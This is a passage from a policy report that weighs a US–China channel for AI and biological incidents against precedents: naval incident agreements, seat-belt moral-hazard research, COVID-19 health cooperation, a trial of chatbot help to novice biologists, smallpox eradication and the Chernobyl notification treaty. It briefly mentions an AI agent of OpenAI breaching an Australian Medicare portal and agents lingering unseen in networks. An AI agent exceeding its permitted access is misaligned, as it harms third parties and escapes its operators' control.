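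The reviews seem to have changed behaviour on both sides. In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that when Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers. Secrecy helped the reviews work. An undated article for the U.S. Naval Institute describes a stamp that restricted review papers to American and Soviet readers. It also describes a Soviet admiral who admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him.

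In the best-known count, incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo takes this count from an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and cites no navy records. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, but gave no number. A review on the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* page reports that the historian David Winkler lists just over 300 incidents since 1972 involving the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies together. At 40 a year, the Soviet incidents alone would have passed 300 by 1980. Either the number kept falling, or Winkler used a stricter definition than McVadon.

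The Soviet case also includes behavior that looks like moral hazard. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that after several calm years, changes in American policy and strategy brought the two fleets into closer contact. In the 1980s the US Navy sailed through waters that Moscow claimed, to show that the United States rejected the claims. During one such voyage in the Black Sea in February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones.

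This sort of boldness fits the objection, but the agreement probably did not cause it. The agreement applied to the high seas, so it gave ships little protection in waters the Soviets considered their own. Washington also had a separate reason for the voyages, to contest Soviet legal claims. The agreement did help afterwards. Griffiths writes that admirals from both navies discussed the ramming frankly at their annual meeting four months later, and that their advice led to a political settlement the following year.

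### The US–China agreements of 1998 and 2014

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 provided for meetings like those under the 1972 agreement but included few of its rules. American negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because they did not want to treat China as a Cold War enemy. The two defence ministries added rules of behaviour for ships in November 2014 and for aircraft ten months later.

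| | US–Soviet, 1972 | US–China, 1998 | US–China, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Governments | Defence ministries | Defence ministries |
| Rules for crews | Detailed | Almost none | Detailed, but non-binding |
| Signals between ships | Agreed in the first year | None | Taken from a regional naval code |
| Review | Yearly; delayed six months in 1985 | Yearly; Beijing has cancelled meetings | Uses the 1998 meetings |

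Redden and Saunders say that the Americans came to the meetings to work out safe procedures for crews, while the Chinese wanted to discuss the wider dispute over whether American forces should operate near China. Griffiths concludes that the agreement did nothing to prevent or resolve the EP-3 collision of April 2001, although the two sides discussed the collision at a special meeting in Guam that September.

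Another gap became obvious in March 2009, when five Chinese vessels obstructed an American surveillance ship, the USNS *Impeccable*, and tried to snag the cable it was towing. Only one belonged to the navy. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered the other four, which were two civilian government vessels and two cargo ships. An AI channel that covers only what governments do has a similar weakness, because most advanced agents belong to companies.

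Doshi (2020), in *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, judges the US agreements with China much weaker than the US–Soviet ones they imitate. Erickson, in *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, notes that neither the 1998 agreement nor the 2014 rules can be enforced. The same is largely true of the 1972 US–Soviet agreement, which relied on complaints and professional embarrassment, and these work only if a navy's leaders want their crews to behave.

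The U.S. Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* (2023) counts more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between the autumn of 2021 and the autumn of 2023. That is more than in the previous decade, according to the full report, quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. The average yearly rate therefore rose at least fivefold, from fewer than 18 to about 90.

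Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, said the count covered reckless manoeuvres, approaching too fast or too close, and releasing flares or chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. The total was nearly 300 including intercepts of allied aircraft, according to another U.S. Air Force report. The Pentagon called the intercepts a "centralized and concerted campaign" to change American behaviour, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Lives Are at Risk’*. Admiral Samuel Paparo, soon to command American forces in the Pacific, said he believed Chinese pilots had orders to be more aggressive. If so, better rules would not have stopped the intercepts, because the pilots were acting deliberately.

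### What else changed

Too much else was different to conclude that the 1972 agreement worked and the Chinese ones failed. Redden and Saunders report that incidents between the superpowers fell sharply in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before talks had begun, then rose again in 1970 during a huge Soviet naval exercise. If 100 incidents a year describes the bad period just before the agreement, some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

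The agreement was also one of nearly a dozen that the superpowers signed at the same summit, when relations were improving. Moscow had its own reasons for wanting restraint, including doubts about the skill of its younger captains. Stephen Burgess of the US Air War College told the South China Morning Post, in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*, that a similar deal with China would require better relations first. Rivals may already be prepared to behave better by the time they are willing to sign such an agreement.

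The counts also don't include how often the two sides met. A fall from 100 incidents to 40 is a 60% drop, but if ships had also met half as often, the risk per encounter would have fallen by only 20%.

The intercept figures have the same problem, and a worse one for testing the seat-belt objection, which is that agreements encourage *American* risk-taking. The figures measure what Chinese pilots did. Testing the objection requires knowing how many surveillance flights the United States flew near China, and how close they came, before and after each agreement, and the Pentagon's count does not include that. It is also one side's count of the other's misconduct, and much of it was secret until the Pentagon chose to publish it.

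The timing makes it even harder to blame the channels for the rise in intercepts. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) reports that the two defence ministries had no contact at leader level from August 2020 to April 2022, and Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022. For most of the two years in question, at least one of these contacts was missing. The lack of contact might have caused the rise, or the same hostility might have caused both.

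By 1972 Soviet spy ships were operating off both American coasts, so each navy was exposed to the other's harassment. In the 2000s, by contrast, China did not conduct surveillance near the United States on the scale that the United States did near China. A country is more likely to accept safety rules for risky operations if it also conducts them. On AI, China is closer to the Soviet position of 1972 because its companies also build and release powerful agents, although Beijing may still see the American laboratories as the ones taking the risks.

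### What drivers did

Economists have studied whether safety devices lead actual drivers to take more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Sam Peltzman examined the devices that the US government had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them, but Peltzman found no reduction in deaths. His figures over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers took more risks.

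His result depended on estimating how many people would have died without the rules, which is difficult when drivers, cars and roads are all changing. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, had a better test because American states had passed seat-belt laws in different years. Cohen and Einav compared states over time and allowed for the possibility that people wear belts more where driving is more dangerous. If belts made drivers careless, deaths should have risen among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts do not protect. They found no significant evidence of this. Belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road safety agency had assumed.

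The later study is more convincing about seat belts, and it weakens the idea that people always offset a gain in safety by taking more risks. It is less useful for understanding governments, because a state's road deaths reflect the average habits of millions of drivers, most of whom aren't trying to frighten anyone. A US–China channel has only two users, and they sometimes take risks on purpose.

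Peltzman argued that safer cars led drivers to take more risks, which harmed pedestrians. A channel between Washington and Beijing protects the two countries that have it. If it made them bolder, some of the extra harm would fall on countries without a channel of their own, as OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal fell on Australia.

### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

The break-even formula can include moral hazard. A channel with answer rate r and effectiveness e leaves a share 1 − r × e of the original danger in each crisis. If the number of crises rises by a share m, the total danger becomes (1 + m) × (1 − r × e) times what it was. The benefit disappears when this equals 1, which gives

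**m = 1 / (1 − r × e) − 1**

With the 30% answer rate assumed earlier and an effectiveness of 20%, r × e is 6% and the threshold m is about 6.4%. On the base figures, a rise of that size in the frequency of crises would mean one every 18.8 years instead of every 20, a change too small to detect in the historical record. Including the channel's running cost of $20 million a year lowers the threshold only to 6.2%.

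| Answer rate | Effectiveness | Rise in crises that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 20% | 6.4% |
| 30% | 50% | 18% |
| 60% | 20% | 14% |
| 100% | 20% | 25% |

The same formula applies to Peltzman's study of car safety devices. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, driving had to become 20% more dangerous to cancel their benefit, and he concluded that it had. A much smaller increase in risk-taking would cancel the benefit of a weak channel, so moral hazard is a more serious objection to it than its low running cost would suggest.

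However, a weak channel should also give people less reason to take risks, provided they know it is weak. The worst case is a government that trusts the channel too much. Suppose officials believe that the other side will always answer and that an answer cuts the danger of a crisis by 20%. They could let crises become 25% more frequent and believe the overall danger was unchanged. If the other side actually answered only 30% of the time, the overall danger would be 17.5% higher than with no channel at all. A president who tells the public that an AI hotline has made the country safe therefore takes a risk, even if the equipment works perfectly.

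### Would an alert line make anyone careless?

An alert channel between two governments gives AI developers little reason to relax. After an incident, a company would still have to pay its legal bills, repair its reputation and win back its customers. An alert to Beijing would not have spared OpenAI from having to search its records after the incidents of 2026. An alert might even add to a company's troubles, since its own government would have to learn the details first. A developer could benefit if a quick explanation prevented Chinese retaliation or sanctions, but that possibility seems too remote to influence how engineers supervise an agent.

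Politicians are a more likely source of moral hazard. A government with a channel can cite it as a reason to reject stricter rules for AI companies. Suppose a testing law would prevent 10% of crises and would certainly pass without a channel. With the base answer rate and an effectiveness of 20%, the channel would do more harm than good only if it cut the law's chance of passing by more than 57 percentage points, which is hard to believe. But if the law would prevent 30% of crises, a cut of 15 points would be enough. A channel could plausibly have that effect in a close vote in Congress, especially under a president who already opposes limits on AI.

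An American commander deciding whether to send autonomous drones near the Chinese coast would be unwise to rely on a call to Beijing, because Beijing has often left such calls unanswered. Chinese commanders have more reason to expect an answer from Washington. So if a military line emboldens either side, it may be China, which is the reverse of what the seat-belt metaphor implies. Still, neither side's commanders are likely to base their plans on a civilian desk that handles technical notices about runaway software.

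A state could also abuse an alert line by deliberately sending an AI agent into a foreign network and then reporting the intrusion as an accident, hoping to avoid retaliation. This might work once or twice, but a series of similar "accidents" would be hard to explain to experts who kept a record of them.

The yearly naval reviews also let each navy see the other's habits and complain about them. Godek and Elmgren base their proposed AI dialogue on the 1998 agreement and include reviews after incidents. The 1972 agreement is a better model for those reviews because its own were private and covered patterns as well as single events. Reviewers of AI incidents would also need a rough total of the agents each country's companies are running, a kind of figure missing from the naval counts. Without it, they could not tell whether a rise in incidents came from carelessness or wider use.

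## US–China health cooperation before and during COVID-19

The closest precedent for a channel about biological danger is the partnership between American and Chinese disease experts. The two governments expanded it after the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, but by the end of 2019 the United States had withdrawn most of the partnership's American staff from China. When COVID-19 appeared, the heads of the two countries' disease agencies, who were old friends, spoke by phone within days. Their calls did not lead to an early public warning or to an American team in Wuhan.

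### What the two countries built after SARS

SARS began in southern China and killed 774 people. China waited more than two months to report it to its own people and to the World Health Organization (WHO), according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. In 2004 the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (US CDC) agreed to improve China's monitoring of influenza.

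*A ten-year China-US laboratory collaboration* (Shu, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that China's influenza network grew from 8 laboratories and 31 hospitals to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals by 2014. The Chinese government paid for most of the expansion, and the Americans helped with training and quality checks. More than 2,500 Chinese health workers received training.

Both countries benefited from cooperating. When a new influenza virus spread from North America in 2009, US CDC sent its genetic sequence to Beijing, where scientists used it to make test kits. The directors of the two countries' disease control agencies also held regular conference calls. In 2013 a dangerous bird flu, H7N9, infected people in China. Chinese scientists reported the first case to WHO within a week of receiving the specimen and shared the virus with foreign laboratories. Two American epidemiologists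 travelled to China to work on the outbreak. Shu and colleagues worked for the agencies they praised, but their account of what each side shared is specific enough to check.

A separate programme, begun in 2001, trained Chinese epidemiologists to investigate outbreaks. Its American adviser worked inside China CDC, and former advisers told Reuters that colleagues there often became friends. In 2014 both countries sent laboratories and medical staff to West Africa to fight Ebola, and they later supported the creation of an African disease-control agency.

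### The cuts before 2020

US CDC's staff in China fell from about 47 to 14, and the number of Americans among them fell from eight to three. Reuters' *US slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak* dates the higher figure to January 2017, when President Trump took office, but *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0* (Greenberg, 2020) dates it to March 2019. The largest cut was to work on HIV, but the programme for detecting new diseases lost all four of its Americans.

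The embedded adviser, Linda Quick, left in July 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to Reuters' *Trump administration axed CDC expert job in China months before coronavirus outbreak*. Three other American agencies closed offices or moved experts out of Beijing in 2018 and 2019.

The US CDC said China no longer needed an American adviser because its own experts had become so capable. Money was another reason, since the funds Congress had provided after the Ebola epidemic ran out in 2019. But an American official who had worked in China told Reuters that the White House had also pressed agencies to cut their programmes there because it considered the relationship one-sided.

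### From the first alert to the WHO mission

On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals an urgent notice about an unexplained pneumonia. The notice leaked onto Chinese social media within minutes. George Gao, the head of China CDC, learned of the outbreak from the internet because hospitals had not reported their cases to his agency as the rules required, according to a New York Times reconstruction carried by The Japan Times (2020). ProMED, a US-based alert service for doctors, spread the news abroad the next day.

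Gao then began telephoning foreign colleagues, including Jeremy Farrar, the head of Wellcome, a British medical charity. After their call, Farrar told two Wellcome colleagues in a confidential message that the disease was not SARS, that Wellcome had nothing to do for the moment, and that he expected a Chinese announcement within 48 hours. He later admitted that he had been wrong. The message is included in his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

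On 3 January Gao spoke to Robert Redfield, the director of the US CDC. When Redfield pressed him, Gao said there was no evidence that the disease spread between people, according to RealClearPolicy's *The Plague Year* (2020). Gao may have believed this, since officials in Wuhan were hiding infections among medical workers from the experts Beijing had sent.

Chinese laboratories already knew that a new coronavirus was causing the outbreak. China's National Health Commission, which oversees China CDC, had ordered commercial laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over and forbidden scientists to publish findings without permission. Officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release and to have four state laboratories confirm the result, according to the Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020). Those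 aims were reasonable for a few days, but they did not require Beijing to keep a finished genetic sequence secret.

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, sequenced the virus on 5 January and urged the authorities to act. The next day China's top health official ordered Zhang's laboratory closed, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP report on how the search for the coronavirus origins turned toxic*. Earlier press reports had dated the closure to 12 January, the day after Zhang's sequence appeared online, which made it look like a punishment for publishing. If the AP account is right, the closure had already been ordered when Zhang released the sequence on 11 January. He released it from a plane about to take off for Beijing, after his Australian colleague Edward Holmes called and urged him to do so. Three Chinese state institutions published their own sequences within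 about a day.

Redfield and the US health secretary, Alex Azar, had offered China a team of experts on 6 January. Redfield told Gao he could send 20 people within 48 hours, but China never accepted. Redfield and Gao spoke again on 8 January. Gao was agitated and said the virus was infecting medical workers and passing between people.

Neither man raised a public alarm. China's leaders privately concluded around 14 January that they were probably facing a pandemic, but waited six days to warn the public, as the Associated Press (2020) reported. They closed off Wuhan on 23 January. Two American experts finally entered China in mid-February as members of a WHO mission. By then the country had reported more than 75,000 cases.

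### What scientists shared and officials withheld

| Information or help | First known or offered | Reached foreign experts or the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of the outbreak | 30 December | 31 December, through a leak | 1 day |
| A new coronavirus as the cause | 27 December, in a commercial laboratory | 4 January privately; 9 January officially | 8 days; 13 days |
| Full genetic sequence | 2 January, in a state laboratory | 11 January, from Zhang | 9 days |
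| Spread between people | 8 January at the latest | Redfield the same day; the public on 20 January | None; 12 days |
| American experts | 6 January | 16 February, with WHO | 41 days |

Information about the cause of the disease and its spread between people travelled faster through personal contacts than through official ones. On 4 January Stanley Perlman, a coronavirus expert in Iowa, texted a Chinese colleague, who moved the conversation to an encrypted app and confirmed the rumours. The virus's genetic sequence became public through the friendship between Zhang and Holmes, and within two days the American company Moderna and US government scientists had used it to design a vaccine.

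However, contact between scientists could not secure anything that needed official permission, such as a public warning or visas for a foreign team. The Associated Press found that China CDC raised its emergency level in early January but had no authority to alert the public. Gao ran this national agency, yet he had expertise without authority, the same gap that Xiao describes in AI.

The delays were harmful because the outbreak was growing fast. According to later Chinese data, it became 100 to 200 times larger between 2 and 30 January, which at a steady rate means doubling about every four days. At that rate, the outbreak would have grown seven- to tenfold in the 12 days between Gao's second call and the public warning. A 12-hour wait for a reply, like the one after the EP-3 collision, would allow growth of only about 10%, so slow replies matter much less in an outbreak than slow permission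 to share information.

Redfield's calls also show that an answered call can do harm, a possibility the break-even formula leaves out. On 3 January, a man he trusted gave him a false reassurance, and Farrar passed on a similar one. A channel should therefore require the sender to separate what officials have checked from what local authorities have told them.

### Accusations over the origin

President Trump at first praised Xi's handling of the epidemic. In March 2020 he began calling COVID-19 the "Chinese virus", while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. The same month China expelled reporters from three American newspapers. Trump later said the virus had come from a Wuhan laboratory. He also cut ties with WHO, which he accused of helping Beijing hide the outbreak. Recordings of internal meetings obtained by the Associated Press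 suggest instead that China had given WHO little information, and that WHO praised Beijing in public in the hope of getting more data.

These accusations damaged the search for the virus's origin, but a later investigation by the agency, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), found that Chinese authorities began obstructing the research in the first weeks of January 2020, before the public quarrel with Washington. It also found that rivalry among Chinese scientists and officials contributed. Laboratories later closed, foreign scientists had to leave, and China barred some of its own researchers from travelling abroad. Scientists still cannot say with confidence how the pandemic began.

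The quarrel gave both governments a lasting reason to be careful with samples and records. A government that shares early evidence of an outbreak may give its rival material for an accusation or a lawsuit, and it would fear this more after a suspected attack.

### Would more Americans in Beijing have helped?

Bao-Ping Zhu, who once held Quick's job, thinks governments "could have moved much faster" if an American had still been in the post. Thomas Frieden, a former director of US CDC, thought an adviser might have helped. Their argument is plausible because Quick trained the epidemiologists China sent to outbreaks, and some of them might have told her things they would not tell a stranger.

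Scott McNabb, who worked at US CDC for 20 years, doubts that she would have made much difference, since China was silencing its own doctors. A White House spokesman said that even 100 Americans would have made none. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gao's experience partly supports him. If the head of China CDC had to learn of the outbreak from social media, an American working there would probably have learned of it the same way.

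Redfield knew by 8 January that the virus spread between people, so an adviser in Beijing such as Quick could have warned Washington at most about nine days earlier. US CDC did not tell Americans to prepare for an outbreak at home until 25 February, 48 days after Gao's call. Nine more days would have helped a government ready to act, but there is little sign that Washington was ready.

The case for blaming Chinese secrecy is stronger, but it does not explain why cooperation worked in 2013. Xi was already president then, and China reported H7N9 promptly and let American epidemiologists help. One difference is that H7N9 rarely spread between people, so admitting to it did not mean closing a city. Another is that relations with Washington were better and more Americans were working in Beijing. Two outbreaks are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

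The cooperation of 2020 is best described as a partial success limited by secrecy. China told the world about COVID-19 much sooner than it had about SARS, and the virus's genome sequence came out in time to speed up tests and vaccines. The American cuts probably delayed warning by days at most. They may have hurt the chances of a joint response more, because China had accepted American epidemiologists in earlier outbreaks but did not this time.

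### How much AI helps a would-be attacker

The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

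Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.759). The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

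This should reassure people who feared that a chatbot could already turn anyone into a virologist, but it is weaker evidence about the future. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants also worked alone, whereas a terrorist group might recruit someone with training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists in the 1990s and still failed with anthrax before it turned to nerve gas. AI might have helped such a group more than it helps a beginner.

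An analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but they would not prevent failures caused by poor manual skill. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, reprinted from The Economist, reports that recent models score 55% to 61% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which leading experts averaged 22%. But the trial found little benefit from models that already did well on such tests, so a high score is poor evidence of what a person could do with the model's help.

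Developers base their risk classifications largely on caution. Jackson (2025) explains in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Bad Actors Create Bioweapons* that OpenAI's "High" level for biology means a model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training". In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out such help, a much weaker claim than having observed it. They were still adding tests and access restrictions in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In the same article, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said he expected a major disruption or even a large biological attack within a year. This is one person's forecast, and the trial provides little support for it.

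The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, gives a different assessment. It describes a small planning exercise that compared Reflection's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reflection concluded that neither gives a novice material help with a biological weapon. The exercise was too small to support so firm a conclusion. Its results were not statistically significant, and one participant's unusual score distorted them. Reflection also judged the added risk of its model partly against what a Chinese company had already released. If developers in both countries reason this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, so shared testing standards would be a useful subject for the SI Dialogue.

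### What a channel could do about an attack

The first warning of an AI-enabled attack might come before anyone falls ill, such as when an AI company notices a suspicious series of questions or a DNA supplier refuses an order. RAND (2026) recommends nine layers of defence, including monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs among companies and governments. A US–China channel could carry such a warning if the suspect were in the other country. The channel would help less with open models like Kimi K3, because nobody can monitor a copy running on a private computer.

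Once people were ill, the other government would need to know how the disease spread and what had caused it. Official early warning failed in 2020, although international rules already required China to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. A bilateral promise would be no stronger formally, but it might work better if each government gave named health officials standing permission to send a short list of facts, such as case numbers and whether medical staff were infected, without asking their superiors each time. Gao had no such permission, and Beijing would give up real control by granting it.

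In 2020, sequence data also reached the world late, and only because a scientist defied an order. Publishing the whole sequence was right for a natural virus, but publishing an engineered pathogen's sequence could give imitators instructions. A private channel would then have an advantage over a public website, because one government could send the other just what it needed to make a test. Physical samples are harder to obtain. American scientists had to wait until the virus reached the United States in January 2020 to study it from a patient of their own. After an attack, police would treat samples as evidence, giving officials another reason to keep them.

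The next task would be to deny state involvement. In 2020 the two governments instead encouraged suspicion of each other. A denial would be more persuasive if it came with samples and an invitation to investigators, because experts still cannot fully determine who is responsible for a biological attack. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

Shared controls on synthetic DNA could prevent an attack rather than just limit the damage, but they played no part in 2020. On 5 November 2026 the United States announced that federally funded researchers must buy such DNA from approved suppliers, who have to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days, 王 (2026) reported for Chinese readers in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. They do not cover buyers without federal funds, a gap that the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants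 Congress to close (*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). They also apply only in the United States, so a customer turned away by an American supplier may find a less careful one abroad.

Market pressure may close the second gap faster than diplomacy. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening standards to keep access to the American market. This could work for Chinese companies that sell to American universities, but companies with only domestic customers would have no reason to change. Washington and Beijing would still need to agree on which sequences to screen for and how to warn each other about a buyer who splits an order among suppliers in both countries. Specialists could work out these details in ordinary meetings, well before any emergency.

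## Warnings and joint work between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, and the United States has since given Russia accurate warnings of terrorist attacks. Soviet silence after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident led to a treaty that is the closest legal precedent for an AI incident alert. These cases show that rivals can help each other without trust, but also that a government may ignore an accurate warning.

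### The campaign against smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed at WHO's annual assembly that the organization eradicate smallpox, which then killed about two million people a year. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but still had hundreds of imported cases a year. According to Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative*, Zhdanov argued that a worldwide campaign would cost less than having every country vaccinate its people forever. He offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year, freeze-dried to survive in hot countries.

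The United States showed little enthusiasm for the smallpox programme because it was paying for a WHO campaign against malaria and regarded smallpox as a Soviet project. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year. But the malaria campaign was failing by the mid-1960s, and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries. In May 1965 President Johnson announced American support for eradicating smallpox, which was a cheap and uncontroversial way to show these countries that the United States cared about them.

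WHO expanded the smallpox campaign in 1966 and put an American epidemiologist, Donald Henderson, in charge. The Soviets had wanted a Russian, but one of their officials later told Henderson that they had "checked you out" and would support him. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which compares the campaign with efforts against malaria, repeats a story that WHO's director-general wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would take the blame when the campaign failed. But Henderson's Japanese successor, Isao Arita, remembered the director-general defending the goal of eradication.

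*Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) points out this conflict and argues that American accounts neglect what other countries achieved before 1967. Peru was free of endemic smallpox by 1955, for example, and Pakistan began a national campaign in 1961, followed by India in 1962. This evidence suggests that the superpowers were more the campaign's largest suppliers than its originators.

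The Soviet Union gave about 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of smallpox vaccine used. The United States provided money and more than 100 technical staff. *Smallpox Eradication*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts American spending at $32 million. The United States had been spending $15 million to $20 million a year on controlling smallpox at home, so the savings from ending that work covered its contribution in about two years. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

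### Why the smallpox campaign worked

Smallpox was unusually easy to find. It had no animal host, and almost everyone who caught it developed a rash, so officials in Washington, Moscow and Geneva could agree on where the disease was and whether the eradication campaign was succeeding. By contrast, an AI agent inside a network may leave no visible sign for weeks, as in the Medicare case.

Sharing the vaccine also gave away no military advantage. Its principle dated from 1796, and neither side had to reveal a weapon or a secret laboratory to use it. The earlier partnership on polio had carried almost as little military risk. The American virologist Albert Sabin sent his virus strains to Moscow, where Soviet scientists tested the resulting vaccine on millions of children (Hotez, 2017, *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*).

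WHO gave the rivals a neutral place to work and took credit that neither would have conceded to the other. It did not have to handle everything, and the Soviet Union gave about 1.4 billion doses, more than 80% of its total, directly to the countries that needed them. WHO's larger contribution was to set common standards and give specialists somewhere to settle problems discreetly. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be weak, Henderson raised the problem privately with his Soviet counterparts, and they improved the vaccine.

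Manela adds that political leaders lost interest once they had approved the campaign, which left the specialists free to run it. The same neglect would suit regular exchanges between AI testers, but it would be dangerous in an incident channel, where someone may need a leader's decision within hours.

### A secret weapon made from smallpox

While Soviet factories were making vaccine for the campaign, Soviet military scientists were turning the virus into a weapon. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the weapons programme, defected to the United States in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, he told the CIA that the Soviet Union had stockpiled several tons of a highly lethal strain, in breach of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had run an illegal biological weapons programme, but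 the estimate of the smallpox stockpile's size rests largely on Alibek's word. Alibek also wrote that the strain came from India, where a Soviet medical team had collected it in 1967 while helping to fight the disease.

The weapons programme may have caused an outbreak of its own. In 1971 a fisheries technician developed smallpox after a research voyage on the Aral Sea. Ten people in the city of Aralsk were infected, and three died. Local officials quarantined the city and vaccinated more than 50,000 people. *Release of a Secret Soviet Smallpox Report* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) presents an analysis by the American scientist Alan Zelicoff, who thinks the wind carried the virus to her ship from a weapons test on an island. His theory is plausible but unproven. Soviet health officials suspected that she had caught the disease in port, but they did not know what the army was doing on the island.

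The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign to eradicate smallpox, but it hid a 1971 outbreak in Aralsk from the World Health Organization, which ran the campaign. International health rules required governments to report smallpox, yet the outbreak remained unknown abroad until 2002. Eradication also made a smallpox weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their people.

The campaign still succeeded, because the vaccine worked regardless of Moscow's other plans. But the Americans learned very little about Soviet military laboratories from a decade of daily cooperation. Joint work between CAISI and Chinese testers could likewise make civilian models safer without either government learning what the other's armed forces were building.

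### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other government. On Monday morning, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish engineers first suspected their own reactor, but the mixture of radioactive particles and the wind direction pointed to an accident in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At 9 p.m. that day, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced it in a few sentences.

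Poland, a Soviet ally, received no warning either. Its scientists detected the fallout on Monday, and the government began giving out iodine the next day. Iodine keeps the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine and works best when taken before exposure or soon after. More than ten million Polish children received a dose. If Moscow had sent a warning on Saturday, they could have taken it before the cloud arrived.

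Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak publicly about the Chernobyl accident until 14 May, but he then proposed an international system of prompt warnings. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the explosion. They could act that quickly because Chernobyl had removed any doubt that the treaty was needed. The convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a summary by the OECD NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency. China and the United States are both parties.

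The duty to notify begins when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in an amount that could affect another country's safety. It covers civilian and military reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of radioactive material. The government responsible must tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith". It can tell those countries directly or through the IAEA, which passes the notice on to others.

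In its first message, the government must state what happened, when and, if appropriate, exactly where. It must then supply whatever it knows about the facility involved, the "assumed or established" cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned. It must update this information and, as far as it reasonably can, answer questions from the countries affected. Each party must also name a contact point available at all hours.

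The convention's main exemption is for nuclear weapons. Governments may report accidents involving these weapons but do not have to, although the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, have said they will. A government may also supply details in confidence. The convention does not define how much radiation would matter to another country, so the government reporting the accident judges this first and faces no penalty for getting it wrong.

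### How governments have kept the convention

Japan informed the IAEA on the first day of the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Its later reporting was less satisfactory, and South Korea complained in April that Japan had not told it before releasing contaminated water into the sea.

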